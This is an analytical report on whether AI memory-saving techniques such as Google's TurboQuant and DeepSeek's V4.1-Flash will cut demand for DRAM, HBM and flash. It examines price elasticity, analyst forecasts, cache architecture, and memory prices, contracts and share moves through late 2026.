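An operator could use the saving for longer conversations or a larger model instead of a lower price, and price elasticity would then play no part. In the example, doubling the length of conversations would return each query's memory use to its level before compression, so demand for memory would recover without any more queries. Or the operator could use the freed quarter of its memory to run a model whose weights are 50% larger.

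AI customers have often responded to falling prices by moving to better models. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of any given level of ability fell steeply in 2025, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because demand for computing continues as long as more of it gives better answers. Bu (2026), in *How AI Inference Creates New Memory Demand*, cites Nvidia figures showing that the average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to 30,000–40,000 tokens.

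This is the best reason to expect a rebound larger than the price estimates suggest. However, only growth that compression makes possible counts as a rebound. If operators would have doubled the length of conversations anyway, compression reduces the memory they need. Longer conversations also use more processor time.

Not all customers want the most capable model they can get. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of tokens in December 2025 came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index, when the best available model scored above 0.7. Many customers evidently considered a cheaper model good enough, and they may not want a context twice as long either.

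### Falling demand during a shortage

In a shortage, a drop in demand first shortens the queue of buyers, then lowers prices. To sell every chip, makers with fixed output lower the price until buyers who had found memory too expensive, perhaps phone makers, take what data centres no longer need. The number of chips sold stays the same throughout.

SK Hynix described such a queue when it reported its results in April 2026. Its head of DRAM marketing, Park Joon-deok, said customers were putting volume before price and the company could not meet every request for a long-term contract, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. Sales can also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling when a buyer still needs as much memory. Nvidia halved the memory on a coming processor module because suppliers had not allocated it enough for 2027, Bu reports.

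TurboQuant could hurt memory makers and their shareholders by lowering chip prices, even if it didn't reduce the number of chips sold. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 72% in the first quarter. If its prices fell by 10% while its volume and costs stayed the same, its operating profit would fall by about 14%.

A shortage of computing capacity has a different effect, because operators have customers waiting too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand (Tunguz, 2026, *There's not enough AI*). A company in that position can use freed memory to serve waiting customers at the current price. Queries could rise by a third straight away, even if demand responded very little to price. The elasticities in the table therefore matter mainly for the years after the shortage, when operators will have to attract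 any extra customers they want.

### Savings that do not reach users

The example assumed that the operator passes on the whole saving. If it keeps half as profit, the price falls by 6.25% and the break-even elasticity rises from 2.2 to 4.5. If it keeps all of it and doesn't improve the service, users have no reason to send more queries.

OpenAI passed on savings in July 2026, when its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that the company had made its models cheaper to run and would cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Its most powerful model, Sol, got faster but no cheaper. Competition may be another reason for the cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that customers with rising AI bills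 were limiting their use and looking for cheaper suppliers.

Other prices went up. Google scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Tunguz sees a wider shift from "share-taking subsidies to margin-taking pricing", in which AI companies that sold cheaply to win customers now want to make money from them. A company raising its prices may keep the money it saves on memory as profit.

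Many people also pay a fixed monthly subscription, so making queries cheaper to run doesn't change what they pay for another one. For businesses, the AI bill may be only part of the cost of a task. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, warns that the Jevons analogy "should not be converted into a law". If staff have to check every result, their time may cost more than the AI, and a lower price per token won't lead to many more tasks. This may partly explain why the measured elasticities are so low.

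### The case for higher demand

Most people who predicted in March and April 2026 that demand would rise named or described the Jevons paradox but did not estimate how large the rebound would be. Peter Lee, a chip analyst at Citi, said on the bank's podcast that the effect of TurboQuant was "like Jevons paradox" and would help HBM and server DRAM. *More Tokens, More Chips!* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Lee made the same argument in July about Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

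TrendForce's *TurboQuant Reshapes AI Inference* (2026) appeared three days after Google's post. It predicted that falling inference costs would lead to longer contexts and more AI agents, which would sustain demand for HBM and greatly increase demand for DRAM and flash. TrendForce sells market research to the chip industry. The report's public summary contains no figures to support the forecast and wrongly describes TurboQuant as reducing the number of dimensions in each vector.

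Vijay Rakesh of the investment bank Mizuho told clients to "buy the TurboQuant memory pullback" and kept price targets of $530 for Micron and $710 for Sandisk, the financial news site Parameter reported. He said the amount of flash in AI servers had doubled in a year and spot prices were rising every quarter. These figures show that demand was strong before TurboQuant could have affected it, but not how demand responds when each query needs less memory.

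Rakesh also cited DeepSeek, the move from copper to optical networking, and server virtualization as precedents. Customers had to buy new equipment to benefit from optical networking. Server virtualization, which is software that lets one physical server do the work of several, is a better match. Investors had expected it to reduce server sales, but according to Rakesh it expanded the market. Parameter's account includes no sales figures for that period.

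Rakesh and KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equity, who had a $700 target for Micron, were both defending existing recommendations. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, Rajkumar argued that compression would relieve bottlenecks without destroying demand over the next three to five years. His claim is weaker than the Jevons paradox and easier to believe, because it doesn't require compression to increase demand.

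Tudor also reported in the Financial Times that analysts and researchers outside the banks thought TurboQuant was more likely to increase demand for memory than to reduce it. They included Kwon Seok-jun, a South Korean professor, and Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI hardware. Kwon's opinion is more independent because Kwon didn't sell chips or set target prices, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate.

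Nvidia's newest processors only partly support Wang's argument that more powerful models will need better hardware. HBM per processor rose by only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra to its successor, Vera Rubin, according to the Nvidia blog post *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026). Better hardware may therefore mean more processors, each with about as much memory as before.

SK Hynix had the most obvious interest in the outcome, but it also made one of the better arguments. Song Chang-seok, its head of NAND marketing, said on the April earnings call that methods like TurboQuant use "the same memory more efficiently to enable a wider range of AI services". Song said longer contexts and more simultaneous users would ultimately require more memory. The argument doesn't depend on lower prices, and it fits the way customers have traded up to better models. It also describes quite well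 how an operator would use machines it already owns. But Song gave no figures, and an operator planning its next purchase might still decide it needs fewer machines.

Several of these forecasts also do not distinguish between the claim that memory demand will grow and the claim that compression will make it grow faster. If queries doubled in a year for reasons unrelated to compression, memory demand in the illustrative example would rise by 74%, using the elasticity from Demirer and colleagues, compared with 100% without compression. SK Hynix would be right that customers needed more memory, but investors who had paid for 100% growth would have paid too much.

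### The case for lower demand

Fewer well-known people were sceptical, but the sceptics had better numbers. The strongest case comes from Demirer and colleagues, who published their estimates three months before Google's post and did not discuss memory chips. Fradkin also worked for Amazon, and two of the other economists worked for Microsoft. Both companies buy a lot of memory, so they would gain from cheaper chips, but they also sell AI services, so they would benefit from a Jevons effect. It isn't obvious which result they would have preferred.

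If the elasticity for AI is near 1 and memory is half the cost of serving a query, price cuts alone can't restore the lost demand for memory. This holds even if the estimate is off by a fairly large amount, since memory would have to make up about 90% of the cost for an elasticity of 1.11 to be enough. A full rebound would therefore have to come from long-run growth, from longer contexts and larger models, or from customers who are already waiting. All three are plausible, but Demirer and colleagues didn't measure any of them.

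Andrew Rocha of Wells Fargo was the most prominent sceptic among the bank analysts, but he warned about wide adoption without estimating how much demand would be lost. Creative Strategies' *The Next Debate in Memory Is Duration, Not Demand* lists the things that could change its view of the memory market, including how quickly more efficient designs begin to affect forecasts for later years.

Elmeleegy's post, which Nvidia published to promote its systems, cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which the amount of AI-agent work per dollar rose by up to 30 times. HBM per processor rose by only 3%. If a Vera Rubin processor costs at least as much as its predecessor, the HBM needed for a given amount of this work fell by as much as 97%. Use would have to grow about 29-fold to offset a fall that large. This is Nvidia's best case, and some of the gain may come from moving data to cheaper memory and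 SSDs. But the saving is far larger than TurboQuant offers, and customers get it by buying new processors with HBM attached.

The debate was still going in September 2026. Fan (2026) wrote in *AI efficiency fuels Jevons Paradox debate over HBM demand* that OpenAI's new agent model might raise total memory demand even if each task became cheaper. That month, Insider Monkey questioned in *DeepSeek Cut Its KV-Cache HBM Need 75% and SSD Need 87.5%* whether AI use and memory demand would keep rising together.

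## DeepSeek's own memory-saving model of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek formally released V4.1-Flash, a model designed to need far less memory for its KV cache. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is subtitled "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression". In March the company's name had been a metaphor for what TurboQuant might do to memory makers.

The release is a better test of the March arguments than TurboQuant was, because hardly anyone was using Google's method in March, while V4.1-Flash went straight into DeepSeek's commercial service and anyone could download it. It also saves memory directly, whereas the shock of January 2025 was mostly about low training costs. According to the release notice from DeepSeek (2026), the cache needed a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage that the previous generation did.

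### From V2 to V4

DeepSeek had been shrinking its caches for more than two years. V2, released in 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one shorter list of numbers and all the heads derive their keys and values from it. V3 kept this design. V4, released as a preview in April 2026, also merged the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one.

three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) gives the size of the cache for a million tokens in each generation:

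| Model | Main change | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Latent attention | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8-bit storage | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | Several tokens per entry | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Layers share caches, 4-bit storage | 0.89 GB |

The April release saved much more memory than the September one. V4-Flash needed 7% of V3.2's cache, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* also reports, and saved 43 GB per million tokens, while V4.1-Flash saved another 2.5 GB. Yet the press does not seem to have reported any effect of V4's release on memory shares. One possible reason is presentation, since the September notice named HBM and SSDs, the products that memory makers sell. Investors tracking AI models' memory needs would have had more reason to worry in April.

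### How V4.1-Flash stores its cache

V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters. It uses 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. It accepts up to a million tokens of context.

Each of its 40 layers keeps its own keys and values for the last 128 tokens, a span called the sliding window. This part of the cache doesn't grow with the conversation. For older text, the model uses global caches, which only four layers compute, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The other layers that look further back read one of those four caches. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps an entry for each token, so each new token adds 2.5 entries on average.

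An entry has two parts. The main part is a list of 512 numbers at 4 bits each, plus a one-byte scale for every 16 numbers. The other is a shorter index key of 128 numbers, with four bytes of scales. The model uses the index keys to find the 512 most relevant entries and reads only those in full. The settings in DeepSeek's technical report give the size per token:

2.5 × (256 + 32 + 64 + 4) = 890 bytes

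Llama-3-70B's uncompressed cache takes 368 times as much.

The saving is larger on SSDs, where DeepSeek stores idle caches, because it also discards part of the cache. With V4, saved sliding windows took up almost half of that space, although users rarely needed them after the first few minutes. DeepSeek now keeps the windows briefly in server DRAM and doesn't save them to the SSDs. If a user comes back later, the model rebuilds them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. An exact rebuild would mean processing 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window depends on the one below. Dropping the windows roughly halves the storage, and the global cache has shrunk to a quarter of its former size, so the total falls to about an eighth.

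DeepSeek promises to keep global caches for at least 72 hours, and it had configured V4's storage to keep caches for the same time. In March it seemed plausible that operators would use smaller caches to keep old conversations cached for longer. DeepSeek's minimum did not change, so it appears to have used the saving to reduce storage per user.

### Retrofitted and built-in compression

TurboQuant compresses the cache of a model that has already been trained, while DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work with a small cache. With either approach, going from 8 bits to 4 saves somewhat less than half of the storage. Most of the rest of V4.1-Flash's fourfold saving comes from sharing caches between layers. An operator can't simply add this sharing to an existing model, because each layer has learned to use its own keys and values.

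| | TurboQuant, 4-bit variant | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | About 1/1.7 of FP8 | About 1/4 of V4-Flash |
| Accuracy | 96% of baseline in reasoning on Qwen3-30B | "Marginal" loss from 4-bit storage, according to DeepSeek |
| Speed | Slower than FP8 in vLLM's tests | Arithmetic per token grows by a quarter from 4,000 to a million tokens |
| How to adopt it | Change a setting | Switch models or train a new one |

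Training the model with rounded numbers helps accuracy because its weights can adjust to the rounding. DeepSeek did this for the global cache but left the sliding windows at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. Like TurboQuant, V4.1-Flash has to convert the 4-bit numbers back before computing attention. But each layer reads at most 512 global entries per token, so this work stays small however long the conversation becomes.

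DeepSeek did not publish a test of the finished model with and without its cache compression, so how much the compression reduces accuracy is uncertain. V4.1-Flash scores 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, compared with 54.4 for V4-Flash, but it also has almost twice as many parameters and newer training data. Training alone can make a large difference. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that fine-tuning raised V4-Flash's scores above those of the much larger V4-Pro on independent tests, with no change to the architecture.

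The base version of V4.1-Flash matched or beat V4-Pro on several tests of knowledge and code, but it fell behind on LongBench-V2, which tests understanding of long texts and gives the result most relevant to the cache. It scored 45.2, against 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. The small cache may explain some of the gap with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro's greater size could explain it too. DeepSeek warns that the model could pick the wrong entries, or perform worse because of the approximate rebuilding, in situations that its tests did not cover.

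The small cache does not seem to limit the model much on other work. In October DeepSeek released new weights for the same architecture, and according to vLLM the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computer tasks, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

TurboQuant is much easier to adopt than DeepSeek's model. To get DeepSeek's saving, an operator has to replace the model its customers use and have the hardware to run the new one. The model's files take up about 511 GB, and the AI company Helix found them too large for the layout it had planned. Training a comparable model takes even more work, since DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens. But labs that regularly train new models can include such a design in the next one. Built-in compression will therefore probably spread more slowly than a software setting like TurboQuant, but save more memory where it is used.

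### Larger weights and more server DRAM

V4.1-Flash can need more HBM than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache, because DeepSeek also made the model larger. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters. The next table assumes 4 bits per weight for both models and uses the cache sizes given above.

| Cached text per copy of the model | HBM for V4-Flash | HBM for V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 176 GB | 285 GB |
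| 50 million tokens | 312 GB | 321 GB |
| 200 million tokens | 822 GB | 454 GB |

The new model needs less HBM than V4-Flash only when each copy holds more than about 53 million tokens. A server with four of Nvidia's H200 processors has room for about 20 million, according to vLLM, so a small operator that switched from V4-Flash would need more HBM for the same conversations. A very large service could save a lot of HBM. In its notice, DeepSeek invites inquiries from customers planning to use 2,000 processors and a storage cluster.

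DeepSeek thus used part of the saving for a larger model, which is one way demand for memory can recover without lower prices. But it also announced that from 14 September V4.1-Flash would answer all requests to V4-Pro, whose 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. The switch would have saved more than 500 GB of weights for each copy of V4-Pro it replaced, much more than most operators could save on caches. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect.

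DeepSeek also moved some of the model's data to ordinary server DRAM. V4.1-Flash has a further 196 billion parameters in Engram, a set of large tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The tables take up almost 200 GB, and operators can keep them in server DRAM. DeepSeek also sets aside 10% of each machine's DRAM for recent sliding windows. The design reduces the need for flash storage the most, as Jake Silverman of Bloomberg Intelligence had predicted for TurboQuant.

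The design also weakens one of the main reasons to expect HBM demand to grow. SK Hynix and TrendForce had expected longer contexts to use up the memory that compression freed. With V4.1-Flash, another million tokens of context add less than 1 GB to a system that already holds hundreds of gigabytes of weights. vLLM concludes that "weights and batch size, not cache, set the capacity limit". If other models use this design, HBM demand will depend mostly on how large the models are and how many copies operators run.

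### The fall in Korean shares on 11 September

Samsung fell 3.5% and SK Hynix 2.2% on Friday 11 September, the day after the release. Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the news had added to existing worries about technology shares and higher US interest rates. Most investors expected a short setback. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026) also mentioned weaker US technology shares, rising bond yields and more expensive oil.

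DeepSeek probably caused only a small part of these losses. Daily moves of 5% or more were still common for both companies, so falls of 2–4% were not unusual. SK Hynix leads in HBM and would be expected to fall more than Samsung if investors were mainly worried about HBM, but it fell less. The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond also weakened, according to 三立新聞網's *DeepSeek籌備上市！估值上看11兆 新模型嚇壞記憶體股*, although Nanya has no HBM business comparable to those of the three big makers. In March, SK Hynix had lost 6.2% in one day after a blog post about a method that saved less memory.

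Both stocks were also more than 25% below their peaks by then, after a steep fall in July, and traded at about four times expected earnings, compared with 19 times for chipmakers worldwide. Such a low multiple usually means investors already expect profits to drop, so another reason to expect a drop affects the price less.

Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer at Eugene Asset Management, said the model could raise concerns about chip demand in the near term, but that new models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI would matter more because they increase the use of AI. This resembles the view that DeepSeek's R1 raised demand in 2025 because of what it could do. By 20 November the two Korean shares had fallen by about a third in three months, but the analyst interviewed in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026) was worried about cuts in AI spending.

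### Usage and memory demand

V4.1-Flash made Insider Monkey doubt whether AI use and memory demand would keep rising together. With this model, active caches would have to hold four times as much text to fill the same HBM as before, and storage would have to hold eight times as much to fill the same SSDs.

理財周刊's *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026) added that high prices were causing the savings. Makers of PCs and phones had begun to choose smaller memory capacities, and by September server buyers were starting to do the same. On this view, DeepSeek designed its model to use less memory for the same reason, which suggests that a long shortage will produce more such designs. The savings from these designs may also outlast the shortage, because a lab has little reason to give up a smaller cache that works, whereas a PC maker can go back to larger modules when prices fall.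 High prices can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024, before the shortage.

The usual reply is that cheaper caching will increase use. DeepSeek said it was passing its savings on to customers. TechNode (2026) lists the new off-peak prices per million tokens as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output.

These prices matter most for AI agents, which resend their whole history to the model at every step. Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens adds 2,000 new tokens and receives 1,000 in return. The step costs 0.008 yuan with a cache and 0.106 yuan, or 13 times as much, without one. The cached history accounts for a quarter of the 0.008 yuan, so even free caching would cut the price of the step by only 25%. With a history of 500,000 tokens, it would cut the price by about 60%. Further compression could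 therefore encourage very long tasks, but it would do little for shorter ones.

DeepSeek may not have needed lower prices to attract more use. *DeepSeek V4正式版拟于7月中旬上线* (罗 and 郑, 2026) reports that the company had cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter of its previous level in June and then announced that prices would double during busy hours. A company that charges more at busy times probably has more customers than it can comfortably serve, and it can use freed memory to serve them. However, the shortage at those hours could be of computing power, which a smaller cache only partly relieves.

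Most of the usage figures come from before September. Digital Today reports that V4 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in June. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that total token use there had nearly tripled since March, with DeepSeek leading the growth. V4-Flash's cache was a fourteenth the size of V3.2's, so a threefold increase in use would still have left the total memory needed for caches far below its earlier level. But the increase covers all models on the site, and it doesn't show how much text each request kept in the cache. There are no comparable figures for V4.1-Flash, so nobody outside DeepSeek can yet tell whether its use has grown fourfold.

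Demand for SSDs shows no sign of a collapse. Fan (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye AI inference boom*, reported in November that South Korea's SSD exports had risen 584%, and named KV caching for agents and long contexts as a source of demand. Much higher flash prices probably account for part of the increase, and buyers may have placed many of the orders before DeepSeek's release. 中财网's *DeepSeek V4.1性能跃升 国产算力需求加速释放* (2026) cites Chinese brokers' research notes predicting that the cheaper model would increase sales of Chinese AI chips, but the sales growth it mentions came in the second quarter, before the model existed.

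There is no clear evidence yet that other labs have copied the design. They could have started on something similar before DeepSeek's technical report came out, because DeepSeek drew on published work. In the report, DeepSeek credits YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model's layers share a cache made by the lower half, and cites several other methods for sharing between layers. Companies with closed models rarely describe their caches, so some of them may already use something similar. A lab that began work on such a model after reading DeepSeek's report might well still have been training it in December.

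## Memory prices, orders and profits after March 2026

SK Hynix doubled its quarterly revenue between the first and third quarters of 2026, and its operating profit rose faster. Contract prices for DRAM and NAND flash kept rising. If TurboQuant or DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash reduced demand for memory, the reduction was too small to stop either trend.

### Prices and profits by quarter

The price changes below come from TrendForce and are relative to the previous quarter. The trade site Evertiq published the figures for the second half of 2026 in *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). The DRAM forecast for early 2027 is from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). SK Hynix's results are in trillions of won.

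| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract price | NAND contract price | SK Hynix revenue | SK Hynix operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (forecast) | +55–60% (forecast) | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (estimate) | +8–18% (estimate) | 104.6 | 83.3 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | +8–13% (forecast) | – | – |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% (forecast) | −5% to 0 (forecast) | – | – |

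Evertiq printed the NAND estimate for the third quarter as "18~13%", which could mean 8–13% or 13–18%, so the table gives 8–18%. SK Hynix's third-quarter results and nine-month totals are from Quartr's *SK hynix Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction. The company's operating margin rose from 72% in the first quarter to 80% in the third.

Any dip in spot or retail prices around Google's announcement was too brief to show in the second-quarter results. SK Hynix's revenue was 51% higher in the second quarter than in the first, and *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) names prices as the main reason for the company's earnings.

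HBM brought in only 9.4 trillion won of SK Hynix's 79.3 trillion won in revenue that quarter, although the company leads the HBM market. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 49 trillion and flash 21 trillion. A fall in HBM orders would therefore have hurt the company mostly by freeing wafers for ordinary DRAM, its largest source of revenue, and lowering the price of that DRAM.

SK Hynix's HBM shipments were 7.4% below what analysts had expected, but HBM prices were 6.1% above expectations. If customers had wanted less HBM, its price would probably have been below expectations too, so it is more likely that SK Hynix chose to make less of it because ordinary DRAM had become so valuable.

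In January, HBM sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM. By 27 November, a 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. That is about $30 per gigabyte. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because spot prices can be well above what large buyers pay, but HBM's price premium has clearly shrunk, while it still needs about three times as much wafer as ordinary DRAM.

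Samsung's and Micron's DRAM revenue also grew in the third quarter, but more slowly than SK Hynix's. The third-quarter figures are TrendForce's, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| DRAM revenue | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $61.0 billion | $72.8 billion | +19.4% |
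| SK Hynix | $38.6 billion | $55.3 billion | +43.4% |
| Micron | $36.0 billion | $39.8 billion | +10.4% |
| All makers | $154.7 billion | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

TrendForce attributed the third-quarter price rises mainly to North American cloud providers, which had ordered more server DRAM than their multi-year supply agreements covered. These were the buyers best placed to use TurboQuant, and they wanted this extra memory six months after Google's post.

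### Prices against quantities

Most of the growth in revenue came from higher prices. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion in 2026, an increase of 303%, which puts 2025 at about $154 billion. Its November figures imply that 2026 will come in higher, at about $680 billion. Revenue would then be 4.4 times that of the year before. SK Hynix expects the industry's demand for DRAM, measured in bits, to grow by about 25% in 2026. If shipments grew at the same rate, the split is:

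4.4 times the revenue ≈ 1.25 times the bits × 3.5 times the price per bit

Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in August that NAND flash revenue would grow by 372%. SK Hynix expects bit demand to grow by just under 20%, so the average price per bit would be about four times that of 2025. Part of both increases comes from a shift towards more expensive products, such as the SSDs that data centres use. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) similarly noted that the AI products that bring in most of the industry's revenue sell in small numbers at very high prices.

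The 25% rise in bits is a poor measure of how much more memory customers wanted, because the makers could not have shipped much more. It also does not reflect a shift between customers. TrendForce expects smartphone production to fall by 15 to 20% in 2026, according to the trade magazine Circuits Assembly, and PC makers have been fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models to keep costs down. Data centres' purchases have therefore grown faster than the total, partly by taking memory that would otherwise have gone into new phones.

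In March, SK Hynix said that methods like TurboQuant would ultimately lead customers to need more memory. Record profits are weak evidence for this, because the makers would have earned most of them even if they had sold the same number of chips at the higher price.

### Orders and long-term contracts

By autumn, customers had committed to purchases years ahead. SK Hynix said in October that long-term contracts covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, 권 reports. Including contracts still under negotiation, it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make until 2029. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said customers had taken more than 75% of the company's output for 2027 (Moadel, 2026, *SK Hynix Sinks 5% as China's CXMT Aims at Server Memory*). Samsung expected the shortage to last until 2028.

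Wang (2026) reported on 30 October, in *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance reportedly seek 10-year DRAM deals*, that the three Chinese companies were also asking Samsung and SK Hynix for server DRAM under contracts that would run as late as 2035. No one can forecast memory needs that far ahead, so these requests are stronger evidence that buyers fear going without memory than of how much they expect to use.

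Long contracts also delay any effect of compression on orders. Suppose an operator signed a contract in the summer for 100 units of DRAM a year, then found in the autumn that a smaller KV cache let it manage with 85. It would still have to take the 100, or at least pay for them. It would first buy less outside its contracts, and later order less when the contracts came up for renewal. Sales under contracts signed in mid-2026 could therefore be strong even if the need for memory has since fallen.

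The contracts have also slowed the rise in prices. TrendForce estimates that nearly half of the volume customers buy is now subject to a price ceiling. Makers of PCs and phones also can't absorb much higher prices. So the fall in DRAM price growth from more than 90% a quarter to 10–15% is not in itself a sign that demand from data centres has fallen.

Sources disagree about DRAM supply in the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. But SK Hynix told investors it would ship about 25% more DRAM, measured in bits, in the fourth quarter than in the third, and TrendForce also expected shipments to grow. Han's sources may have been describing the supply left for smaller customers after the makers had fulfilled their contracts.

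### Memory shares from April to November

Micron's shares closed at about $396 on the day of Google's TurboQuant post and fell until 30 March. They then rose for almost three months and reached a record on 22 June, as did Sandisk's, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, DRAM Fall Sharply From Record Highs*. On 14 October, after several sharp falls, Micron's shares were still at about $925, more than 130% above their close on the day of the post.

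Investors had many other scares over those months, and reports on two of the five largest or best documented mentioned efficiency. The American figures for 23 June and all the figures for 14 October were recorded during the day's trading.

| Date | Falls | Reasons reported | Efficiency among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | SK Hynix and Samsung over 12%, Sandisk 11%, Micron 10% | SK Hynix's production plans | No |
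| 7 July | Sandisk 7.3%, SK Hynix 6%, Micron 4.7% | Doubts about AI spending, crowded trades | No |
| 28 July | SK Hynix down by half in a month | Oversupply, high valuations, Chinese competition, cheap AI models | Yes |
| 11 September | Samsung 3.5%, SK Hynix 2.2% | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, US interest rates | Yes |
| 14 October | SK Hynix 5%, Micron 3% | CXMT's plans for server memory | No |

The June crash was the sharpest in a single day. South Korea's KOSPI index fell 10%, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) relays accounts from CNBC and Bloomberg that traders were reacting to an article in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. The article reported that SK Hynix was slowing its expansion of HBM and shifting towards ordinary DRAM, and quoted an official who said that managers had Samsung's huge profits in mind. The shift made sense at the prices of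 the time, but it threatened to add supply to the market that was producing those profits. The sell-off had little to do with sales. Micron had told investors to expect $33.5 billion in revenue for the quarter, 40% more than in the previous one, and Sandisk's data-centre revenue was up 645% on the year, as Moadel (2026) noted that day in *SanDisk Plunges 11%, Micron and Western Digital Slide 10%*.

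On 7 July Samsung reported a 19-fold rise in profit and forecast further growth, but its shares fell, according to Seal in *Memory, Data Storage Stocks Slide in Tech Selloff*. Zavier Wong of the trading platform eToro blamed the fall on concern that spending on AI infrastructure "can't keep growing at the pace that has been driving memory prices", according to Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026). Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (2026) reported that Swissquote analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya called the selling typical of a late-stage bull market, when expectations outrun the business.

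Three weeks later, SK Hynix had lost half its market value in a month. Financial News' *SK hynix's Market Cap Halved in a Month* (2026) attributed the fall to high valuations and fear that the rush to build for AI would end in oversupply. The Standard's *Korean chip stocks tumble with SK Hynix below US listing price* mentioned efficiency, reporting that cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 had led investors to question whether AI would need as many advanced chips and as much HBM as they had assumed. But it also listed doubts about Nvidia's financing of its own customers, the strong stock-market debut of the Chinese memory maker CXMT, and Apple's reported lobbying for permission to use Chinese chips.

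The size of the July fall probably owes more to how investors had positioned themselves. A Goldman Sachs basket of volatile shares that had recently risen fast lost about 37% that month, according to *Micron, Sandisk, Sk Hynix* (2026), a German market report. Investors were selling recent winners generally, not just memory shares. But such baskets may well hold memory shares, so the 37% loss may partly reflect the fall it is meant to explain.

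The October losses began on the 12th, after CXMT (ChangXin, which had pushed Samsung and SK Hynix out of cheaper DRAM) disclosed progress on a denser chip. Investors feared that CXMT would use the design for server memory, where margins are highest. A fund of memory shares fell 4% on the 14th, twice as much as a broad technology fund. In *Micron Falls 5% as China's CXMT Targets Server Memory; SanDisk Drops 4%*, Moadel (2026) was puzzled that Sandisk had dropped 4% on the 13th, because it makes no server memory. In March, too, investors had sold shares in companies whose products the news barely affected.

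SK Hynix's record results at the end of October did not settle these doubts, and by 20 November its shares and Samsung's had fallen by about a third in three months. After March, the press wrote far more about supply and AI budgets than about how much memory AI needs.

### Memory's growing share of AI spending

TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that DRAM and NAND flash will take up 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It attributes the increase to both higher prices and larger purchases. It also expects total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that the providers' spending on memory will more than double from 2026 to 2027.

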